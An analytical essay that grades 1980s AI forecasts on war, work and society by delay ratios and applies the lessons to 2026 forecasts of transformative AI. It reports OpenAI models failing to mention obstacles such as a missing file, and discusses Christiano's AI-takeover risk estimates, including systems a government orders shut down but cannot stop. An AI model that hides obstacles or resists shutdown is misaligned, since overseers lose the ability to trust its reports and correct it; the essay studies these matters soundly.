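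Scores on reasoning tests have changed just as fast. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) appeared, people could solve all of its puzzle environments and the best models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

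Reliability is weaker. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. An employer could not leave such an assistant unsupervised for long, though OpenAI says extra instructions greatly reduce the problem.

Physical work lags furthest behind. No robot cooks, cleans and washes clothes in ordinary homes, and factories still employ millions of people. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving sight and movement for vastly longer than abstract reasoning, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and which people are not very good at.

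| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's AI scientists: machines equal human mental abilities | 2004 | Not across the board | Wrong |
| The same scientists, later date | 2034 | Not across the board | Not yet due |
| Moravec: 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | 2010 | By 2004 | Right |
| Moravec: the same for $1,000 | 2030 | 2020 | Right |
| Moravec: robots reason far better than people and move about as well | About 2038 | Strong reasoning, weak movement | Not yet due |
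| Vinge: intelligences greater than ours | 2083 at the latest | Only in some fields | Not yet due |
| Vinge: the future becomes impossible to predict | No date | No agreed measure | Cannot be graded |
| Kurzweil: a computer becomes chess champion | 2000 | 1997 | Right |
| Kurzweil: first, disputed passes of the Turing test | 2010 | 2014 | Right but late |
| Kurzweil: an undisputed pass | 2020–2070 | Passed in short conversations | Not yet due |
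| Kasparov: no computer beats a grandmaster | 2000 | One did in 1988 | Wrong |
| DARPA study: networks nearly as complex as a bee's nervous system | 1993 | About 2012 | Right but late |
| Neural-network businesses: machines recognise handwriting and faces | No date | 1990s and 2010s | Right |
| Dreyfus brothers: programs using experts' rules never surpass them | No date | True of most, with exceptions | Partly right |
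| Dreyfus brothers: no machine imitates expert intuition | No date | Go in 2016, speed chess in 2024 | Wrong |
| Dreyfus brothers: networks may also fail at common sense | No date | Mostly capable, with lapses | Partly right |

### What counts as human-level

Several of these grades depend on what "human-level" means. If it means passing for a person in a five-minute typed conversation, machines got there by 2025. If it means beating the best specialists at a demanding intellectual task, a computer did so at chess in 1997. If it means being able to do any office job for months as dependably as a competent employee, machines have not reached it yet, and they are further away if the job includes physical work such as plumbing repairs.

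An average score can hide a task that a machine cannot do. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, and a machine does nine of them twice as well as a person but cannot do the tenth. Its average score is 180 per cent of the human level, yet the employer still needs a person. A researcher who looks at the average could therefore conclude that the machine is more capable than a person, while an economist who counts jobs could conclude that it is not.

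Nilsson's scientists were forecasting mental abilities, so clumsy robots in 2034 would not count against them, but unreliable AI office assistants would. If passing for a person in a short conversation were enough to meet the forecast, their early date would be graded "right but late" instead of "wrong", with a delay ratio of about 2.1 (41 years instead of 20).

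## Which ways of reasoning gave good forecasts

Many of the forecasts that failed came from people who knew their subject well, and a few that succeeded rested on poor arguments. The main ones are listed here so readers can compare their reasoning. A dash means no delay ratio applies, for example because the forecast had no date.

| Field | Author and year | Claim | Due | Grade | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
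| War | DARPA, 1983 | A vehicle scouts 50 km of open country | 1992 | Wrong | At least 4.8 |
| War | DARPA, 1983 | Computers recognise 10,000 words from any speaker | 1992 | Right but late | 1.1 |
| War | DARPA, 1983 | A complete assistant advises pilots in combat | 1993 | Wrong | At least 4.3 |
| War | DARPA, 1983 | Software helps to direct naval battles | 1993 | Partly right | – |
| War | Ogarkov, 1984 | Conventional weapons gain reach and power | No date | Right | – |
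| War | Parnas, 1985 | Research will not make the SDI software possible | 2005 | Right | – |
| War | Eastport Study Group, 1985 | A missile defence denies Soviet planners confidence | 2010 | Wrong | At least 1.6 |
| War | Barnaby, 1986 | Warfare becomes completely automated | 2006–2016 | Wrong | At least 1.3 |
| War | Army's reviewers, 1987 | Most robot projects need at least 10 to 15 years | 1997–2002 | Right | – |
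| Work | Leontief, 1983 | Massive unemployment | 2013–2023 | Wrong | At least 1.1 |
| Work | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1983 | Clerical jobs grow at about the average rate | 1995 | Right | – |
| Work | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1983 | The number of typists grows | 1995 | Wrong | – |
| Work | Levin and Rumberger, 1983 | Far more new jobs in kitchens than in programming | 1990 | Right | – |
| Work | Nilsson, 1984 | Wages become a small part of income | 2034 | Not yet due | – |
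| Work | Leontief and Duchin, 1984 | Clerical work falls to about 11% of jobs | 2000 | Wrong | At least 2.4 |
| Work | Leontief and Duchin, 1984 | 18% fewer bank tellers | 1995 | Right but late | 3.3 |
| Work | Hunt and Hunt, 1986 | Average to slightly below-average clerical growth | About 1996 | Right | – |
| Society | ICOT, 1981 | 100 million inferences a second | 1992 | Right | 1.0 |
| Society | ICOT, 1981 | Computers converse and understand speech and pictures | 1992 | Right but late | 3.8 |
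| Society | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Japan gains an unequivocal advantage | About 1995 | Wrong | – |
| Society | Boden, 1983 | The public depends less on professionals | 1993 | Right but late | 3.9 |
| Society | Nilsson's AI scientists, 1984 | Machines equal human mental abilities | 2004 | Wrong | At least 2.1 |
| Society | Dreyfus brothers, 1984 | Programs using experts' rules never surpass them | No date | Partly right | – |
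| Society | Moravec, 1988 | Ten trillion operations a second for $1,000 | 2030 | Right | 0.8 |
| Society | Rosenberg, 1988 | People trust fluent programs too much | No date | Right | – |
| Society | Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer becomes chess champion | 2000 | Right | 0.7 |

### Counting the grades

The tables for the eight groups of forecasts contain 95 grades, excluding the two component grades for the military advisers, which only summarise other grades. In the count below, a forecast is optimistic if its author expected machines to do much more and mostly welcomed that, alarmed if the author expected harm or upheaval, and sceptical if the author expected less change than other people did.

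| | Right | Right but late | Partly right | Wrong | Not yet due | Cannot be graded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 7 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Work | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Society | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Optimists | 8 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 53 |
| Alarmed | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Sceptics | 14 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 23 |

Some of the labels are arguable. Ogarkov counts as alarmed, although he may have wanted the weapons he described, and the government's labour economists count as sceptics only because they expected fairly ordinary growth.

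Sceptics did best. Of the forecasts that can now be judged, sceptics got 14 out of 21 right, compared with 5 out of 18 for alarmed forecasters and 8 out of 45 for optimists. Optimists usually predicted the right direction but the wrong date. They made 16 of the 18 forecasts that came true late, and the median delay ratio for those 16 is a little over 2.

The sample is too small to show that sceptics reason better. DARPA's 1983 plan accounts for 19 of the optimists' 53 grades. Even if the sceptics' 21 settled forecasts were independent, their 14 successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 83 per cent. Nine of those successes concern jobs, and on other subjects the sceptics were right only five times out of nine. They also had an easier task, because most things that people predict do not happen by the stated date. The cut-off date matters too, because six of the optimists'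 16 late successes, including ICOT's forecast of computers that could converse, would still have counted as wrong at the end of 2020.

### Extending a hardware trend

Forecasts of computing power did very well. Moravec's two dates for ten trillion operations a second were both too late, and ICOT reached its target speed on time. To help explain such successes, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest asking whether a trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The growth of computing power probably would have, because it averaged the efforts of many engineers in many fields and did not depend on one discovery.

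They call this kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem needing insight is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2014, and no trend at the time could have shown when a proof would come.

A hardware trend is a poor guide to what people will do with the hardware. ICOT built fast enough computers on schedule, but they could not converse. Dan Luu, an engineer who graded futurists' forecasts in 2022, cites Patrick Dixon, who correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper but concluded in 1998 that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kurzweil's chess forecast succeeded because chess programs already played better on faster computers. Forecasters could have checked in 1981 whether any program conversed better on a faster computer, and no program did so to a useful degree.

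Expecting the trend to stop was also a mistake in the 1980s. The Defense Science Board's task force thought existing designs would reach their limits by the end of the decade, although the price record showed little sign of this.

### Scaling up from a laboratory demonstration

The vocabulary of speech recognition systems grew from 250 words to 1,000 in about a year, and the same statistical method later worked for 10,000. DARPA's planners reasoned in the same way about driving. They started with a robot that moved slowly down a corridor and calculated how much faster its computer would have to be. Their forecast of the hardware was roughly right, but they were badly wrong about the vehicle.

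Time reported that the $900,000 prototype confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. It also reported that vision would need nearly 10 billion instructions a second, about ten times what supercomputers could do. But a faster computer alone would not have stopped the prototype from confusing shadows with logs.

A demonstration scales well if the remaining errors shrink as engineers add data or computing power, but not if each new setting brings a new kind of error, as hills, curves and shadows did for the vehicle. Forecasters could have checked this by making the task a little harder and seeing how the program failed. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), warned of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that a simple program that works is partway to a machine with useful intelligence.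 Researchers who tried to extend such programs usually found that the number of possibilities exploded.

### Assuming that the current method will succeed

People who expected the existing method to succeed in chess were right, since Deep Blue searched through moves much as earlier programs had, only faster. The businesses that backed neural networks in 1989 were also right about the method, though some of the applications took twenty years or more.

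Most of the decade's money went to hand-written rules, and the assumption failed for them. DARPA's 1983 plan said that the methods for mechanising "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge have solidified". This was untrue of common sense. McCarthy made that point about ICOT the same year.

The effort of building expert systems was the best evidence available at the time. Builders had to start again for each new field, so experience did not reduce the work. A 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes reported that the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The article added that these systems could not learn.

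Sceptics made the same assumption when they treated the failings of the programs of their time as permanent. In a 1965 paper that Armstrong and colleagues examine, Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. But he concluded that nothing could be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent" and looked to non-digital machines instead. He did not foresee that researchers would find other ways to program digital ones.

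### Holding demand and institutions fixed

This shortcut works over short periods because industries and habits usually change slowly. Levin and Rumberger adopted, almost unchanged, the government's projections of which jobs would grow, and their forecasts for kitchen workers and programmers were right.

This reasoning fails when new technology changes prices. Leontief and Duchin expected machines to replace bank tellers, as did Roessner's team, but the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The Austrian researchers had a similar problem with trade and working hours. Their forecast was fragile, since by their own results a small rise in exports would have offset most of the unemployment they attributed to microelectronics.

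Any modeller could have checked this by varying the assumptions about demand as well as about machines. Employment data from the 1970s were also available and showed no fall in clerical work as the first office computers arrived.

Military forecasters also misjudged institutions. The Defense Science Board did not expect the commercial market to produce military machine intelligence promptly, so it said little about weapons built from hobbyists' parts.

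### Arguing from what a task requires

Parnas and McCarthy each asked what a machine would have to do, then whether anyone knew how to make it do that. Parnas argued that a missile shield would have to work in its first real battle, and McCarthy argued that a computer would need common sense to converse freely. These requirements applied to any design, so neither argument depended on guessing which design engineers would choose.

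The Dreyfus brothers reasoned from how people do a task. They argued that because experts use intuition, machines would need it too. But by 1984 chess programs had been improving for years without anything resembling a grandmaster's intuition, so the brothers already had reason to doubt their argument.

Armstrong and colleagues found both kinds of argument in a 1980 paper by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined following written instructions to answer questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He argued that he would understand nothing even if his answers were perfect, and that the same was true of any computer program. He put no limit on what programs could do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew forecasts from his reasoning. One was that programs that manipulated symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" would not lead to AI, and that approach did decline. Another was that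 machines built from brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed. That forecast is still hard to grade, because neural networks borrow loosely from the brain but run on ordinary chips.

### Arguing from economic history

In 1984 Nilsson described quite fairly a view he opposed, that AI was much like mechanical engineering, electronics and the other technologies behind earlier automation, and might expand the economy as they had. People who reasoned this way about jobs, such as Drager and Hunt and Hunt, have the best record in the sample. Their argument held because the things that had absorbed displaced workers before, chiefly lower prices and new industries, continued to do so.

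Forecasters who reasoned from history went wrong when they picked the wrong precedent. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote when Japanese cars and electronics were beating American ones, and they expected Japanese computers to do the same. Leontief compared workers to the farm horses that tractors replaced, when he could have compared them to the farm families who left the land over the same decades and found other work. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters who group past cases together rarely explain why those cases belong together.

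Precedent is also little help in forecasting single occupations. The government's economists were right about clerical work as a whole but expected the number of typists to keep growing, even though word processors were already on sale. Precedent was no answer to Nilsson either, because he was writing about machines that could also do the new jobs, which no earlier technology had done.

### Do incentives explain the errors better?

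If Garvey is right that AI forecasts were mainly promises and threats made to obtain money, funding bids should have done worst. DARPA's 1983 plan, a funding bid, did do slightly worse than other optimists' forecasts. Two of its 19 grades are "right" (11 per cent), compared with 6 of 26 settled grades (23 per cent) for the others. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Comparing forecasts within the plan is more useful because they all supported the same request for money. Their delay ratios run from 0.8 for recognising 1,000 spoken words to 7.8 for reading paragraphs of text. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners chose applications that would intrigue the armed services. That may explain why they promised a robot scout, but not why it was so much later than the speech recogniser.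 DARPA's Clinton Kelly added 20 per cent to the vision researchers' estimates, but that is too little to explain a delay ratio of nearly five.

People with different incentives also made similar errors. ICOT had a government budget to justify and Boden was writing for a research meeting, but both relied largely on hand-written knowledge, and their delay ratios are almost the same. Among authors who hoped to sell books, accuracy depended on reasoning. Moravec and Kurzweil were right when they extended trends in computing, while Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about Japan. The effect of incentives on experts' warnings is harder to test. Leontief had no laboratory to fund and was still wrong, and Parnas gave up his place on an official panel to make an argument that has held up.

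Incentives seem to push forecasters towards overstatement. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in 1982 that when funding was scarce researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Incentives may have an even greater effect on how forecasters remember their forecasts. Kurzweil credited himself with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent, and no independent grader has given him a score close to that.

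### What earlier reviewers found

Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, experts' dates varied about as much as other people's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The early date that Nilsson's scientists gave fits this pattern.

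Armstrong and colleagues also studied five famous cases in detail. Four leading experts wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They had broken the problem into sensible parts, but their proposal was far too optimistic. Dreyfus, an outsider, was largely right, though a careful reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth experts over him. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that all the predictors were overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert intuition.

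The 1980s record only partly supports their preference for models. Moravec's calculation beat the guess of Nilsson's scientists, but Leontief and Duchin's elaborate model forecast clerical work much less accurately than the government's simpler one, partly because it made an extreme assumption about word processors. The record better fits another finding they cite, that experts judge well when they get prompt feedback. Speech researchers got feedback from every test and the government's economists from published checks of their old projections, but the designers of battle-advice systems got very little.

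Muehlhauser examined the common belief that AI researchers have always promised too much by reading several histories of the field and tracing well-known predictions to their sources. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers had exaggerated it. The most notorious promise, a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away.

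Muehlhauser concluded that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems. Most of the forecasts graded here fit that conclusion, since they were about particular machines. The collection he used has only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI, two from Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. But the AI scientists whose views Nilsson reported did expect human-level machines, so the belief may have been more common than the published forecasts suggest.

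Luu gave much lower scores. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid selecting people for their successes, and graded each prediction as written. Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Dixon 10 per cent. Since everyone on the list did badly, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50 per cent on predictions for the next few years, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. The successful predictors generally knew their subject in detail and criticised their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Pessimists were no more accurate than optimists. Luu's comparison is weaker evidence than his grading of the futurists because he chose the good forecasters from memory.

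Other reviewers think futurists deserve more credit. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led a foundation that funds AI safety research, commissioned the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers, and reported the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Luu objected that Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu counts as misses, and that Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen. A reader of Karnofsky's report complained in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb had been too strict. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong, although people reached orbit in 1961.

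Scores also depend on how the graders' ratings are combined. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers grade 172 of Kurzweil's statements about 2009, and 42 per cent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". In a follow-up on 105 predictions for 2019, 12 per cent of all ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three predictions rounded to "true". He also pointed out that volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so the overall percentage gave extra weight to those predictions.

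Grades also differed when a model did the scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade Asimov's *Toronto Star* essay about 2019. The model gave the same score as Arb's graders on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had picked out.

The success rate for the 84 settled grades from the 1980s also depends on what counts as a success. It is 32 per cent if only "right" counts, and 80 per cent if "right but late" and "partly right" count too.

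## What the 1980s record implies for present forecasts

Present forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, range from next year to the second half of this century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they are also predicting different events. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median date was 2047 when asked about machines doing all tasks and 2116 when asked about automating all occupations, although an occupation consists largely of tasks.

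### Four present forecasts

The most precisely worded forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier.

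Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was. If the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening at all, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. A straight line between the panel's figures reaches 50 per cent around 2057. The milestone also depends on the panellists' own opinion, so a machine could exist for some time before most of them agreed that it did.

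Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much more urgent warning in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate as near 50 per cent, assuming AI companies take no proactive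 steps.

Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman programmers by 2027, assuming no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption of supplies. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months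 later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent.

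Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to change much more slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that people controlled and absorbed over decades. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still argues that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will.

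They give no date, which makes their view hard to grade, but it can still be tested. Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the view holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through AI that builds better AI. Lifland and colleagues forecast roughly that break for 2027. Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. If AI does take over AI research in 2027 and offices still change slowly, he will have been right about work even though the break occurred.

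### Correcting a date

Suppose someone forecast in November 2026 that an event would happen within three years. DARPA's forecast of driving across rough country had a delay ratio of 2.4 on the loose reading. If the new forecast has the same ratio, three years become 7.2 (3 × 2.4), and the date moves from November 2029 to early 2034. The adjusted date depends almost entirely on which old forecast is used for the ratio.

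| Forecast used for comparison | Delay ratio | Three years become | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes chess champion | 0.7 | 2.1 years | End of 2028 |
| Computers recognise 10,000 spoken words | 1.1 | 3.3 years | Early 2030 |
| A vehicle crosses rough country | 2.4 | 7.2 years | Early 2034 |
| Computers converse and understand speech and pictures | 3.8 | 11.4 years | 2038 |
| A robot scout carries out its whole mission | At least 4.8 | At least 14.4 years | 2041 or later |

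Using a median avoids relying on a single case. Of the 26 main forecasts compared in the previous section, 14 have a delay ratio, and only seven of those have come true. The median ratio for those seven is 1.1, which would turn a three-year forecast into 3.3 years. That figure is too low because it leaves out the seven forecasts that have not yet come true.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Four of the 14 forecasts had come true by a ratio of 1.1, leaving 71 per cent outstanding. Five of the other ten have not yet been open long enough to reach 3.3, the ratio at which the next one came true, so the method leaves them out of the count from that point. Of the five that remain, one came true at 3.3 and another at 3.8. The estimated share outstanding therefore falls to 43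 per cent (71 × 4/5 × 3/4), passing the halfway point at 3.8. At that ratio, a development forecast to take three years would take more than 11.

Fourteen hand-picked forecasts cannot support a precise figure, and the method assumes that the five forecasts that dropped out would have fared like the rest. But the same list gives either 3.3 or 11.4 years, depending only on how one treats the unfinished cases, so anyone who offers a single "historical correction" should explain how they treated them.

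The AI 2027 group corrects its forecasts in a similar way, using its own recent record. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. At 75 per cent (a delay ratio of 1.3), programming would be fully automated in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. Such corrections use more relevant cases than the 1980s provide, but they can go out of date quickly. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario.

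Christiano gave a probability instead of a date, so the correction applies to the period it covers. Multiplying that period by 2.4 turns his chance of close to 50 per cent within three years into the same chance within 7.2 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance within the first three years is still about 25 per cent (1 − 0.5^(1/2.4)). A reader who thinks Christiano is as overoptimistic about the speed of AI as DARPA was about vehicles would still have to take that risk very seriously, unless they had other reasons to doubt him.

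### Forecasts that were too slow

Correcting present forecasts for the mistakes of the 1980s helps only if forecasters are still making them. In 1983, DARPA's planners had to assume that someone would invent programs that could read ordinary text and recognise everyday objects. Those programs now exist, so forecasters no longer have to allow time for inventing them. The older forecasts of human-level AI are also a poor basis for a correction. Coefficient Giving sorted 65 of them and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

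Several recent forecasts erred in the opposite direction. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those that can now be checked with what happened. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores later forecasts, including Todd's own, and cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts by 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress.

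| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2.3% chance of it happening by 2025 | July 2025 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems | August 2025 | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
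| Epoch AI's respondents: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Around the end of 2024 | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |

Todd dates AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem to September 2026, which gives the researchers' forecast about mathematics a delay ratio of less than 0.1. Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems carried a $1 million reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a bolder forecast that was also too slow, in which the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. Lengthening the forecast waits would have made these forecasts less accurate. Multiplying Todd's wait for FrontierMath by 2.4, for example, would have moved his date from 2030 to about 2038.

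At least one forecast of AI's own forecasting ability was probably too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters.

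The people in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI, but not in all technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The institute also found that accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views on the long-term risk of catastrophe. A good record of forecasting AI test scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about an AI takeover.

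### Forecasts that were too fast, and slow adoption

Driverless cars are the best-known recent case of a technology taking longer than forecast. In July 2020 Elon Musk said that by the end of that year Tesla would finish the basic functions of a car that could drive itself anywhere, but in 2026 driverless taxis still operated only in certain cities. Musk's forecast looked less than six months ahead, so the delay ratio, counted to December 2026, is at least 13.

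Smaller errors of this kind are common. Epoch AI's respondents expected AI to solve 88 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 81 per cent. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. AI 2027 described the Chinese state bringing its AI projects together in mid-2026, but its authors concluded that this had not happened. Todd found that when the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

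AI's test results have also run well ahead of its effects on the economy. Todd estimates that 5.7 per cent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and finds no large effect yet on national output or employment. One reason for the gap, according to Epoch AI, is that test tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and little happening at once, whereas an AI researcher may have to work within millions of lines of code.

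These figures support correcting forecasts that infer AI's economic effects directly from its capabilities, but not all forecasts, because many forecasters had already allowed for slow adoption. Most people on the forecasting panel had expected AI to help with only about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and adoption was faster than that. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026.

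On this evidence, moving the dates later would have made recent forecasts about test scores and mathematics less accurate. A delay ratio above 1 makes more sense when a forecast requires machines to work reliably without supervision, as self-driving cars must, or many organisations to change how they work. Even then, the 1980s ratios are better for showing how late a forecast could be than for choosing a new date.

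### A procedure for stating forecasts

Many of the difficulties in grading the 1980s forecasts would have been avoidable if their authors had written down a little more. A forecaster can do this in five steps:

1. Split the forecast into capability (what a machine can do in a test), deployment (how widely people use it) and social effect.
2. Name a resolution criterion for each part, and who will check it.
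3. Give the direction of change and its timing separately, with a probability for each.
4. State the conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, and how likely they are to hold.
5. Write down which observations would change your mind, and by when you expect to see them.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend something similar to the second and fourth steps. They look for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could disprove, then for assumptions its author didn't state. Each hidden assumption they find makes the forecast less certain, because the forecast doesn't apply to futures in which that assumption fails. AI can help with part of this work. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional ones.

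Christiano's forecast is about armed force, since a takeover would leave governments unable to defend themselves, though none of the four present forecasts is about a war between countries. The capability in his forecast is superintelligence, which he gives about a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027. A workable criterion would be that AI beats the best human teams at hacking, scientific research and military planning in tests the developers have not seen. Deployment would mean that developers let such systems run most of their AI research without people checking most of the work. The social effect is the takeover itself, which could be counted as having happened if a major government orders a system shut down and cannot enforce the order.

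Splitting the forecast makes it much easier to test. A year without a takeover would be weak evidence. A sceptic who put the risk at 1 per cent would have given that outcome a 99 per cent chance and Christiano about 90 per cent, so it would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If the sceptic gave superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving within the year, its arrival would favour Christiano by a factor of almost seven.

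He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, and if they stop, his one-in-three forecast will no longer apply. He thinks a takeover could happen even if ordinary businesses adopt AI slowly, because even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. METR's estimate was part of what alarmed him, so a return to the old pace of progress during 2027 would be a good reason for him to lower his figures.

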